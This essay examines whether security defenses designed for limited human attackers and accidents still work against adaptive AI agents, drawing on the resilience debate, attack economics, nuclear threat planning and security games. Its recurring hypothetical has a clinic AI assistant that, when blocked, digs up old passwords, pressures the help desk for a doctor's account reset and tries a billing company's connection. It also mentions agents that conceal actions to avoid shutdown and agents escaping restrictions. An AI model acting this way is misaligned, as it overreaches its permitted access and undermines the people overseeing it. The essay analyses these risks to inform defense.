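# Defenses Built for Human Attackers and Accidents, Tested Against Adaptive AI Agents

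## Resilience as an answer to AI risk, and the objection to it

In debates about artificial intelligence, resilience is the capacity of a society or system to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. Resilience policy operates mostly outside the AI industry. It funds faster repair of insecure software, checks on orders of synthetic DNA, hospitals that can keep treating patients when their computers fail, and agencies that detect problems early. Other policies act on AI systems directly. Developers train the systems to refuse harmful requests, or governments restrict who may build and release the most capable ones.

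Few people reject either approach outright, but they disagree about how far resilience can be relied on. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it their overarching answer to catastrophic AI risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects AI to start improving itself and far surpass human abilities within about ten years, published a prominent reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group objects that ordinary protections work because ordinary attackers are weak, and that a sufficiently capable AI system would not be weak.

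### Accidents, human attackers and adaptive agents

Suppose a small medical clinic keeps its patient records on one server, and a burst pipe ruins the server. A copy of the records in another building solves most of the problem. The copy will work just as well in the next such accident, because where a pipe bursts doesn't depend on where the copy is kept.

Now suppose a criminal wants to lock the same records and demand a ransom. The criminal writes to the receptionist posing as a supplier and, if that fails, tries an old password. A spam filter, some staff training and a second login step will usually be enough. These defenses can be beaten, but this criminal has limited time, some fear of prison and many other clinics to target. Security engineers plan for such a person, whom they call a bounded adversary, meaning an attacker they assume has limited money, skill, time, knowledge or willingness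 to take risks. They usually have good reason to assume this, since no clinic can afford to defend itself against everybody, but the limits they choose can be arbitrary. In *Mickens on Security*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2015) quotes a passage in which the computer scientist James Mickens mocks the villains of security papers for their "fantastic (yet oddly constrained) powers".

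Suppose, finally, that the clinic has an AI assistant. A manager tells it to finish a report on every patient by Friday, but it doesn't have access to half the records. When the server refuses its request, it searches old emails for a password. When the password no longer works, it asks the help desk to reset a doctor's account, and when the help desk hesitates, it tries the connection that the billing company uses. This assistant is an adaptive agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, learns from blocked attempts and changes its route. If the agent damages something, the copy in the other building is as useful as ever. But the measures that deter the criminal are less effective against the agent, because it has no reason to move on to another clinic, the threat of prison does not deter it, and it already has a login.

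An adaptive agent can cause harm whether or not a person intends it. If a thief had set the agent to work on the clinic, the harm would be misuse, meaning harm done by people who use AI as a tool. In the story above, nobody wanted the locks forced, so the harm came from misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursued goals its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control is more serious and means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A clinic that can still switch off its assistant has not lost control in this sense, although writers also use the term "loss-of-control incidents" for cases in which an agent has escaped its restrictions for a few hours or days.

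### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control without drastic policy. Their safety argument starts from the claim that an AI model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In a phishing attack on an employee, for example, the attacker scans social media for personal details, picks a target, has a model write a convincing message, and uses whatever password the victim gives away. A model that receives only the request for a persuasive email has no information showing whether it is for marketing or fraud. Training the model to refuse such requests would block honest users, but without that training it would help the fraudster.

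Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defenses belong downstream of the model, at the points an attack has to reach: filters that scan incoming mail, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that restrict access, and training for staff. They say these protections became effective against human attackers over decades. AI-enabled attacks call for stronger versions, but they argue that "the fundamental approach remains valid", a claim at the center of much of the later dispute.

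Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many people and organizations have access to powerful AI. It includes licenses for developers, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run because their parameters are public. They think such limits would be hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also think nonproliferation would concentrate risk. A single theft or leak would undo the limits, and if thousands of services depended on the same few models, one flaw would expose all of them, much as self-copying programs called worms spread through Microsoft Windows machines in the 2000s.

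Their long and rather mixed list of alternatives includes support for the free press, technical expertise in government, transparency rules for AI developers, early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for software makers to use AI in defense. They consider all of these worth doing whatever AI turns out to be. They also propose, with a warning, measures such as the open release of models and more competition between developers. These would strengthen society if AI is a normal technology, but if it is not, they might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

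In 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published another essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted much of their economics but thought AI dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" government action. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it rests on anticipated harm, burdens companies that did not cause the harm themselves, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Their main objection to such interventions is practical. Nuclear nonproliferation could rely on a physical chokepoint, enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Restrictions might delay access for those months, but someone would still have to use the time to prepare. Distributed defenses do not depend on a single chokepoint. A biological attack, for instance, requires materials, specialized equipment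 and hands-on skill as well as information, and society can add checks on each.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw their precedents mostly from computer security. Worms once caused billions of dollars in damage, and instead of restricting access to computers, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, hardened browsers and operating systems, automated their testing and got better at distributing fixes. Automated bug-finding tools are a similar case. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks, while a symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would drive a program down each path in its code. Both find flaws at a scale no unaided person can match, and both have been free to download for years. Defenders gained a great deal from these tools, partly because they had deeper access than attackers to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that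 the adjustment was painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they expect AI to put under-defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

This history is good evidence that defenders can absorb a very large jump in the capability of attack tools while the attackers stay human. A fuzzer produces a list of crashes, and a person then decides whether to attack, whom to attack and when to give up. Worms are closer to the case of the clinic's assistant because they spread without an operator, but a classic worm repeats the few tricks its author gave it, and a patch that blocks those tricks stops it. Fuzzers and worms therefore provide little evidence about whether defenders could do the same against an attacker that responds to the patch.

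### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort the many measures called resilience. It traces harm along a chain in which somebody develops an AI capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it in a risky way, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Capability-modifying measures change which capabilities exist or who gets them, while adaptation measures act later in the chain. Adaptation can take the form of avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or more costly, defense, which keeps the use from succeeding, or remedy, which limits the damage once it has succeeded. The paper compares capability modification to cutting emissions in climate policy, and adaptation to building for a warmer world.

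Their running example is an attempt to steal an arms manufacturer's secrets through spear phishing, which is fraudulent email tailored to a particular person. They also apply the scheme to loss of control.

| | Spear phishing | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make staff names and contact details harder to find; threaten punishment credibly | Limit automation of high-stakes decisions until systems have proved trustworthy |
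| Defend | Train staff; flag suspicious mail; give few people access, and only with a colleague's approval | Require human oversight; audit decisions; protect whistleblowers |
| Remedy | Plant misleading documents on the servers; give staff with inside knowledge less reason to work for the foreign buyer | Remove harmful AI decision-makers from their roles; share incident reports |

The right-hand column describes a gradual process in which institutions hand over decisions because the machines seem efficient. The remedy works only if people still have the power to take those decisions back, which would be in doubt against an agent that works to prevent its own removal. Bernardi and colleagues offer the examples as aids to brainstorming and do not claim that any particular measure would work.

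Evidence on that point is thin. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Two proponents of resilience contributed to the report, Kapoor as a member of the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser. The report finds that procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. For most measures, it finds little concrete evidence of effectiveness where AI is involved, and its examples, such as offline backups and vaccine stockpiles, come from precedents that did not involve AI.

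Funding is also limited. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for safeguarding societal systems total at most £4 million, and a joint Microsoft and OpenAI fund totals $2 million. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes this covers. Bengio and colleagues judge the known sums small compared with total investment in AI. Private investment in generative AI alone reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The untested measures may still work, but confidence in them rests largely on their record against other threats.

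### From misuse to misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is mostly about misuse. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that further observation could show the risk was zero all along. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They doubt that organizations would give great power to a system that had not first behaved well in small matters. They say a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible would be shut down and redesigned immediately if it stole them or ignored traffic laws on the way. They treat systems that only appear well behaved under testing as an engineering problem, though an important one.

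Narayanan and Kapoor also extend their case to misalignment, writing that hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity "will also serve as protection against potential misalignment risks". In support, they cite existing financial controls and safety regulations, and the defender's ability to examine an AI system's internals. But they argue for this extension in only a few paragraphs, whereas their argument about misuse runs through both essays. The objection is to this extension, which a reader could doubt while accepting everything they say about phishing filters.

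Incidents since then have led Kapoor and Narayanan to address rogue agents directly, and they still argue for resilience. In September 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) devoted more than 13,000 words to cases such as the July intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, a joint disclosure with OpenAI attributed that intrusion to OpenAI's own models. Two months later, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organization and restated the position that society needs a broad portfolio of defenses, of which alignment is only one part and resilience is the most neglected.

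### Mossad or not-Mossad

The AI Futures Project accepts that controls on AI are valuable while systems remain close to human level, because they allow time to find better solutions. It expects them to break down later, and explains why with a joke from *This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014), which divides the attackers a computer user might face into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. In the joke, a good password and ignoring junk email will probably be enough against ordinary attackers, but nothing works against the Mossad. An encrypted web connection doesn't deter its agents, and if they want the data they will replace the victim's phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium.

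The AI Futures Project argues that ordinary cybersecurity is the easy case because defenders can rely on three assumptions. First, they know for certain that some of the people and tools they depend on are on their side, as Gmail's spam filter is for its users. Second, their attackers will spend less on any one victim than a nation-state would. Third, the legal order will survive the attack, since a hacker may escape arrest but will never abolish the law that protects other people's data. None of these assumptions would hold against a hostile superintelligence. People who face opponents of that kind practice espionage as well as computer security, and they worry constantly about the loyalty of their own staff. The CIA, for example, has to consider whether an employee is working for Russia, however good its passwords are. The AI Futures Project concludes that the better plan is to avoid having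 such an enemy, which for AI means solving alignment.

The analogy supports a narrower conclusion than the joke does. Intelligence agencies protect themselves from one another, imperfectly, by vetting people and restricting what each of them knows, so a Mossad-grade opponent is a reason to add defenses while keeping the existing ones. The assumptions also don't all fail under the same conditions. Trust in a known friend can fail with any AI system that has a login and an unintended goal, as it did with the clinic's assistant, which needed no superhuman ability. The legal order is in danger only if AI systems acquire power on the scale of a state. A choice between Mossad and not-Mossad omits the agents between those extremes, which could defeat some protections but not others.

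Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the Mossad case will not arise. They do not expect AI systems to become meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI, and they expect dangerous systems to fail in minor roles before they reach major ones. The AI Futures Project disputes this last point by citing Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which declared itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company restored it after briefly taking it offline, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The episode is evidence against the idea that organizations are inherently cautious in adopting technology, though it does not show that a bank or a hospital would be as careless.

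### What both sides accept

In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will probably remain misaligned in ways tests often miss. They conclude that alignment must not be the last or only line of defense. They also say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is, and that no current system should have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centers or nuclear weapons. Both camps want independent audits, published safety measures and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and think wider use of AI may help defenders.

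The two sides largely agree on building resilience, but they disagree about what happens as AI systems become increasingly superhuman. The AI Futures Project's members expect controls other than alignment to fail then. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such controls to keep helping, but they and their opponents agree in Asterisk that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything, including learning and adapting to new situations, arrives within the next decade.

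## How present defenses rely on attackers' limits

A medical clinic's spam filter and second login step work against criminals largely because the criminals give up. Most attackers are short of money, labor, skill, patience or information. They also fear punishment, need accomplices for some jobs and have limited computing power. Part of the protection that people credit to passwords, guards and laws comes from these limits, and an AI agent shares only some of them.

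### Why most weak targets go unharmed

Everyday internet security depends heavily on the attacker's need to make money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examines why everyone isn't hacked every day. It cites a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users lost control of an account in a given year. If users were only as secure as their weakest defense, thieves would have robbed far more of them.

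Their answer is that a criminal who attacks strangers in bulk pays for the failures as well as the successes. In their model, an attack on n users makes a profit only if

(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) > C

where p is the chance that a given user falls for the attack, G is what the attacker would take from that user, s is the chance that the bank stops the fraud, and C is the cost of the whole campaign.

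Suppose an attack succeeds against 5% of bank accounts and brings in $200 per success, for an average return of $10 per account attacked. If each attempt costs $20, the attacker would lose money and so leaves all the accounts alone, including the 5% that are vulnerable. If the cost falls to $1, it becomes profitable to attack every account. To make the attack unprofitable again, the bank would have to reduce the success rate below 0.5% or the average amount stolen per success below $20.

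Florêncio and Herley give the example of a person whose bank password is the name of the family dog. They suppose that 1% of users do this, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account in a million. If a hundred criminals try the same trick, they all reach the same accounts and have to share the money, so if each account holds $100, each criminal makes an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked. Careless users are fairly safe because the attacker can't tell them apart in advance from the many careful users.

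Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calculated how hard it is for an attacker to tell profitable users from the rest. If one user in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find visible signs that are 500 times as common among profitable users as among other users. For comparison, mammograms have a ratio of about 14.5 in detecting cancer, even with decades of research and millions of examples.

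### Cheaper attacks, and attackers who don't need a profit

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued that language models will change the economics of attacks. Human attackers have to choose between crude attacks on millions of people and carefully researched attacks on a few rich targets. The cost of their labor also protects obscure software. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals concentrate on the popular one. A model that finds simple flaws in obscure programs for a few dollars removes that protection.

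Models can also increase what attackers gain from an attack. Ordinary ransomware encrypts every victim's files and demands a payment, because reading through each victim's computer would take a gang too much labor. Carlini and colleagues tested what models could find in half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its hits were false alarms. A language model found more than 600, with fewer than 5% false alarms. The conventional scan cost about $1.50, while the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. They calculated that the extra cost would pay for itself once a stolen password was worth 40 cents. Without human help, a model also found evidence that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which a blackmailer could use.

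The attacks don't need a reliable model, because if 10% of them fail when the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the revenue. Carlini and colleagues still considered models weaker than expert hackers, but later systems have made that judgment outdated. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, add that a neglected system can be worth attacking even if it holds nothing valuable, because an intruder can move from it into better protected parts of the same network.

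Herley's paper gives a good reason not to overstate this. If attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target continuously, and spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic. But setting up an attack costs something, and turning a stolen password into cash costs more. Cheaper attacks will expose many accounts that are now safe, but thieves will still leave some alone.

An agent seeking access rather than money has no such threshold. The clinic's assistant needed patient records to finish a report, and their resale price was irrelevant. Reading a file also can't be reversed the way a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment. Herley notes that attackers without a financial motive have often achieved their goal once they gain access. Such an agent also doesn't need to search for the few profitable targets, because its task has already determined the target. Florêncio and Herley exclude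 attackers with motives other than money, but they show that an attacker intent on one particular person will look for the method with the best chance of success for its cost. Against that attacker the weakest link matters again, and other people's caution no longer makes up for one receptionist's carelessness.

The agent's attempts still cost money, but the clinic pays for them through its AI subscription. A cap on the assistant's spending would limit the total number of attempts. Although a small haul makes a target less attractive to a thief, a cap would not make the clinic less attractive to the agent.

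### Skill, patience and information

Companies can leave many known software flaws unrepaired for months because skilled attackers are scarce. Writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, requires a large investment before the first victim. Allodi, Massacci and Williams predict in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that criminals who attack in bulk will therefore exploit only one flaw per software version, prefer easy flaws and be slow to adopt new ones. They found this pattern in data on two million attack signatures. A security team that knows these habits can repair the few flaws in common use and postpone the rest. Postponing those repairs becomes dangerous if an AI agent can write a working exploit for any of the remaining flaws in an afternoon.

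Defenses that are mainly tedious depend on attackers losing patience. Zhuo and colleagues describe a common assumption that attackers lack the resources to work through several layers of protection for every target. An agent doesn't get bored, and another attempt adds little to the cost of running it. Limits enforced by the defender's own computer are sturdier. If a bank locks an account after ten wrong guesses, it makes no difference how long the attacker is willing to continue. Florêncio and Herley report that the ten most common passwords in one leaked collection covered about 2% of accounts, so ten blind guesses would fail against about 98% of them.

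An attacker can, however, research a target before guessing. Password-reset questions about schools and pets rely on strangers not knowing the answers, and Herley considered researching those answers too laborious for attacks in bulk. An agent can read a person's public posts in seconds. In the dog's-name example, if it could find the pet and the username for half of all users, it would open one account in 400 instead of one in a million. A long random password would still stop the agent, because there is nothing to research.

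Software makers also rely on attackers' ignorance when they keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) found that immediate disclosure made attacks spread sooner and reach slightly more systems, but also slightly reduced the total number of attacks, apparently because defenders also acted faster. Secrecy gives defenders less time when an agent can find the flaw by reading the code.

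### Punishment and accomplices

Hospitals log who opens each patient's record, partly to deter curious employees, who can lose their jobs or go to prison for snooping. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is being shut down or retrained by its operators, but whether that prospect affects its behavior depends on its training, and an agent that did want to avoid a shutdown might respond by concealing what it had done. Investigators can still use the log to find out what happened and cut off the agent's access. People who direct an agent to commit a crime can still go to prison, so deterrence remains more effective against misuse than against misalignment.

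The need for accomplices is a stronger limit. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit money mules, people who accept the stolen money and send it on by a method that can't be reversed. A mule can handle one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. Herley concludes that recruiting mules, rather than stealing passwords, is what limits this kind of theft. An AI system can write the recruitment messages, but each mule is still a person with a bank account who might refuse or call the police.

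For work on a computer, an agent can run more copies of itself instead of recruiting accomplices, and the copies won't demand a share or inform on it. For everything else it needs people, whom it can pay or deceive. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) found that AI-driven fraud and impersonation were already happening on a large scale, while researchers had demonstrated most AI attacks on software only in experiments. The need for people's cooperation therefore still limits AI agents, but a rule requiring a second person to approve a payment protects only as far as that person can check what the first was told.

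### Computing power and physical access

Encryption depends on attackers' limited hardware and energy more directly than any other common defense. A typical key is one of 2¹²⁸ possibilities. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying them all would take roughly ten trillion years. An AI agent guessing at that rate would need just as long, so it could break the encryption faster only by finding a mathematical shortcut or stealing the key. Guo and colleagues left attacks on cryptography out of their study because they considered them beyond AI at the time, but in July 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had found a shortcut against HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures.

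The agent also needs computing power to run. Running a thousand copies takes about a thousand times the chips and electricity of running one, and somebody has to supply them. This limit loosens as models become more efficient. Carlini and colleagues note that a small 2024 model identified sensitive data more precisely than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore attempt more each year, but the budget still limits the total.

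Physical access is harder to get through software. Some methods of stealing data require a person to stand near the victim's device, and Herley points out that getting close to a million people costs far more than getting close to one. An agent without a body can't pull a cable or carry off a server, but it can send commands to machines that have physical effects. This limit therefore protects a locked filing cabinet better than a building whose doors can be opened over a network.

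### The design basis threat

Most defenders never write down whom they expect to defeat, but nuclear security planners do. They start from a design basis threat, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines as a description of the "type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary" that a security system should protect against. The law defines this adversary and its limits.

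The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), a rule for US power reactors and some nuclear fuel plants, describes attackers who may come in several groups through several entrances, bring bombs by land or water, attack computers and have help from an insider. The commission also assumes that they are willing to die, so this defense has never relied on fear of punishment. The commission keeps the exact number of attackers and their weapons secret.

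The commission deliberately sets its limit below the worst case, reasoning that nobody could list every conceivable attack. The limit is the largest adversary that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defeat. Private guards can't own anti-aircraft missiles, so the commission leaves active defense against aircraft to the military and other federal agencies. About 820 of the 919 public comments had favored steel shields around the plants or a similar barrier. A rule from 1967, when officials worried about an attack on Florida from Cuba, likewise leaves defense against enemy states to the government. If a stronger force attacks, the commission expects the guards to keep fighting with diminishing effect.

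The commission studied hundreds of terrorist attacks to estimate the size of the attacking force. It also considers tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. This is a sensible way to predict human attackers, but AI agents have little comparable history. That hardly matters for an armed assault, since an agent would have to recruit the same kinds of people. Insiders are a greater difficulty because plants screen workers with criminal history checks and drug tests, neither of which would reveal an unintended goal in an AI system with access to the plant's computers.

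In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed making nuclear plants' security requirements depend more on the attackers it assumes. Under *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a plant's owner could analyze whether these "design basis" attackers could cause a radiation release above set doses if there were no guards or emergency action by staff. If they could not, the plant would be exempt from most of the main physical protection rule. Requirements for cybersecurity and staff screening would still apply where relevant. The commission estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years and says plants would remain adequately protected.

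Edwin Lyman, nuclear safety director at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposal would tolerate attacks with worse radioactive releases than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and that local police are a poor substitute for trained guards on site. The exemption is particularly weak if attackers turn out to be stronger than assumed, because today's guards would at least slow them down, while an exempt plant might have no guards.

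### Accidents don't look for the backup

Engineers who plan for accidents can ignore attackers. They estimate how often each part fails and whether one failure makes another more likely. If a cooling pump and its backup each fail once in a thousand starts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a million. Engineers know that failures often aren't independent. In 2011, a single tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Engineers usually address this risk by putting backups in different places and using different designs, so that one cause is less likely to disable them all.

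Unlike a tsunami, an adaptive agent can deliberately target backups. It might disable the backup before touching the main pump, or wait for a day when the backup is under repair. The once-in-a-million estimate then no longer applies, because the agent is causing failures that would rarely happen together by chance. The clinic's second copy of its records has the same weakness, since an agent with an administrator's password could erase both copies if both are online.

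Some preparations for accidents work equally well against attacks. In 2002 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered reactor owners to plan how they would keep the reactor core, the containment building and the spent fuel cool after explosions or fires destroyed large areas of a plant. The plans can work even if no one knows whether a fire was deliberate or who started it. Inspectors later found significant differences between plants, and the commission issued further guidance.

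In the table, "stays" marks limits that still bind an AI agent, at least in part.

| Defense | Limit it relies on | What remains if the limit is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passwords on low-value accounts | Money and labor | Account lockouts, fraud checks and reversible payments |
| Repairing only the flaws that criminals commonly use | Skill | The repairs already made; every postponed one is an opening |
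| Tedious login and paperwork steps | Patience | Limits on attempts that the defender's computer enforces |
| Reset questions and secrecy about software flaws | Information | Random passwords and keys, which no research can reveal |
| Access logs and criminal penalties | Fear of punishment | Evidence for investigators, and penalties for people who misuse agents |
| Reversible bank transfers and second approvals | Accomplices and people's cooperation (stays, but agents can pay or deceive people) | Delays and fraud checks that don't depend on anyone's honesty |
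| Encryption | Computing power, hardware and energy (stays, unless someone finds a shortcut) | Copies of the data kept offline; confidentiality is lost |
| Locked rooms and disconnected machines | Physical access (stays, except where networks control doors or equipment) | Alarms and guards |
| Guards at a nuclear plant | An attacking force no larger than the design basis threat (stays for armed assaults, which need people) | Weaker resistance by the guards, outside forces and emergency cooling |
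| Backup pumps and generators | Failures that occur independently | Backups that differ in design and that the same attacker can't reach |

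## How an adaptive attacker finds the weakest route

Each time the clinic's AI assistant failed to reach the patient records, it learned a little more about what the clinic had protected and tried another route. It was combining probing (testing defenses to learn what they block) with substitution (switching to another target or method when one is blocked). An attacker that does both tends to find a defense's weakest point, so the share of ordinary attacks a defense stops can be a poor guide to how well it will work against this one.

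### When the defender has to move first

Game theorists study this problem with security games. The defender has too few guards to cover every target and must commit to a plan. The attacker watches, works out how often each target is guarded, and then picks a target. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), planners typically assume that the attacker will choose the best response, which is the attack that gains the most against the defense actually in place. Los Angeles International Airport has used a program based on such a game to vary its road checkpoints and dog patrols.

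A defender has one guard and two targets, worth 10 and 4. An attack on the guarded target fails, but if the attacker hits the unguarded one, the defender loses its full value. If the guard always stands at the first target, an attacker who picks at random will run into the guard half the time and take 4 the other half, for an average loss of 2. A best responder will always attack the second target and take 4 every time.

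The defender can improve on this by making the guard's position unpredictable. If the guard is at the first target with probability p, an attack there causes an average loss of 10 × (1 − p), and an attack on the second target causes one of 4 × p. The two losses are equal, at about 2.86, when p is 5/7. The attacker then gains nothing by choosing carefully between the targets, even if the defender publishes the odds. The defender also doesn't need to know what the attacker wants, which is useful against an AI agent whose goal nobody intended.

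One weak point of this guarantee is that it covers only the targets on the defender's list. If the defender has overlooked a third target worth 6, a best responder will take 6 every time. Had the defender known about it, the same guard could have held the average loss to 3.87. The clinic had put its effort into passwords and the help desk and overlooked the billing company, the last route its assistant tried.

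The guard's position each day also has to stay secret. An intruder who read the day's roster would take 4 when the guard was at the first target and 10 when the guard was at the second. The average loss would be 5.71, and the defender would lose less by leaving the guard at the first target permanently. A person watching from the street can learn only the odds, but an agent with a login on the scheduling computer may be able to read the roster as well. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* examines a related problem, that a defender who doesn't know how much the attacker can observe may not know which plan to choose.

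### Attackers who choose imperfectly

Real attackers make mistakes, and a defender may be able to profit from them. The usual way to describe an imperfect attacker is the quantal-response model, in which better targets attract more attacks but worse ones still attract some:

probability of attacking target i = e^(λ × Uᵢ) ÷ (e^(λ × U₁) + e^(λ × U₂) + … + e^(λ × Uₙ))

Here U is the attacker's expected payoff from a target, and λ measures how sharply the attacker tells good targets from bad ones. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the attacker comes closer to a best response. The table applies the model to the guard with two targets. The third plan is the best against an attacker with λ = 0.5.

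| Plan | Random attacker | Attacker with λ = 0.5 | Best responder | Best responder who sees the roster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard always at the first target | 2.00 | 3.52 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Guard there 5/7 (71%) of the time | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 5.71 |
| Guard there 78% of the time | 2.66 | 2.76 | 3.12 | 5.32 |

A plan tuned to the imperfect attacker does 0.10 better if the guess about λ is right and 0.26 worse if the attacker is a best responder. These differences are small in this example, but every defense that relies on an attacker's mistakes involves the same kind of gamble.

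The US Coast Guard has made that bet in practice. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that has scheduled its patrols in the Port of Boston since April 2011. Analysts assigned values to the port's possible targets based on economic damage and loss of life. The program calculates how often boats should visit each patrol area and draws random schedules that match those frequencies. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 would choose almost at random, and one with λ = 4 would concentrate on a single target. The designers treated 0.5 to 4 as the plausible range and chose 1.5, which gave the best average result across it.

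In simulations, this plan did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker throughout the plausible range. When An and colleagues added mistakes by the patrols, it did better at every λ they tried, up to 6. A plan for a perfect attacker makes many targets equally unattractive, so a missed patrol is likely to leave one of them exposed. The λ = 1.5 plan usually has only one weakest target, so a mistake does less damage. Planning for the strongest opponent is therefore not always safest, at least when the people carrying out the plan can make mistakes.

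The system also removed a pattern that a patient observer could have exploited. Before 2011, patrols peaked on one day of the week and thinned out on another, but afterwards that gap disappeared. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged that deterrence had improved, and crews reported more illicit activity in the port. However, the crews had received better patrol guidance at about the same time, so the schedule may not be the only cause. None of this evidence comes from a real attack. The Coast Guard was satisfied enough to extend the system to New York. The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reported that it was then extended to Los Angeles and Long Beach.

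The evidence doesn't establish that a capable AI agent has a much higher λ than a person. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites estimates for people of between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. On the scale of the guard example, where payoffs run up to 10, that is 0.4 to 1.6. If the guard never moved, people in this range would pick the unguarded target 83% to more than 99% of the time. People are already close to best responders when a problem is this simple. Any advantage an AI agent has is more likely to appear when an attacker has thousands of routes to compare.

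Language models also make strategic mistakes. In matching pennies, two players each choose one of two options, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, a bigger prize for one of your options should not change how often you choose it, because your opponent will expect you to favor it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports that six reasoning models, including versions of Gemini, Haiku and Qwen, all leaned toward the option with the bigger prize. An opponent who knew this could exploit it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fitted λ to the choices of language models, but its method simplifies the games so much that the results can't be compared with the human estimates.

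### Testing one layer at a time

Layered defense places several imperfect barriers in sequence, so an attack must pass all of them. If three barriers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, one blind attempt in 1,000 will get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). An attacker who learns only that the whole attempt failed will need about 1,000 tries on average.

An attacker who can work on the barriers separately needs far fewer tries than a blind attacker. This attacker needs about 10 tries to find something that passes the first barrier, then keeps using it and spends about 10 more tries on the second barrier and 10 on the third, about 30 in all. A fourth barrier would raise the blind attacker's total from 1,000 to 10,000, but this attacker's only from 30 to 40.

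The saving depends on two things that the defender can partly control. First, the attacker must be able to tell which barrier stopped the attempt. Many login pages show only that the login failed, not whether the username or the password was wrong, so a stranger has to guess both together. People are often less careful. For example, a help-desk clerk who explains that a reset needs a doctor's approval tells the caller what to obtain next. Second, the attacker must be able to reuse what worked. A login code that expires after a minute prevents this because the attacker needs a new code for any later attempt.

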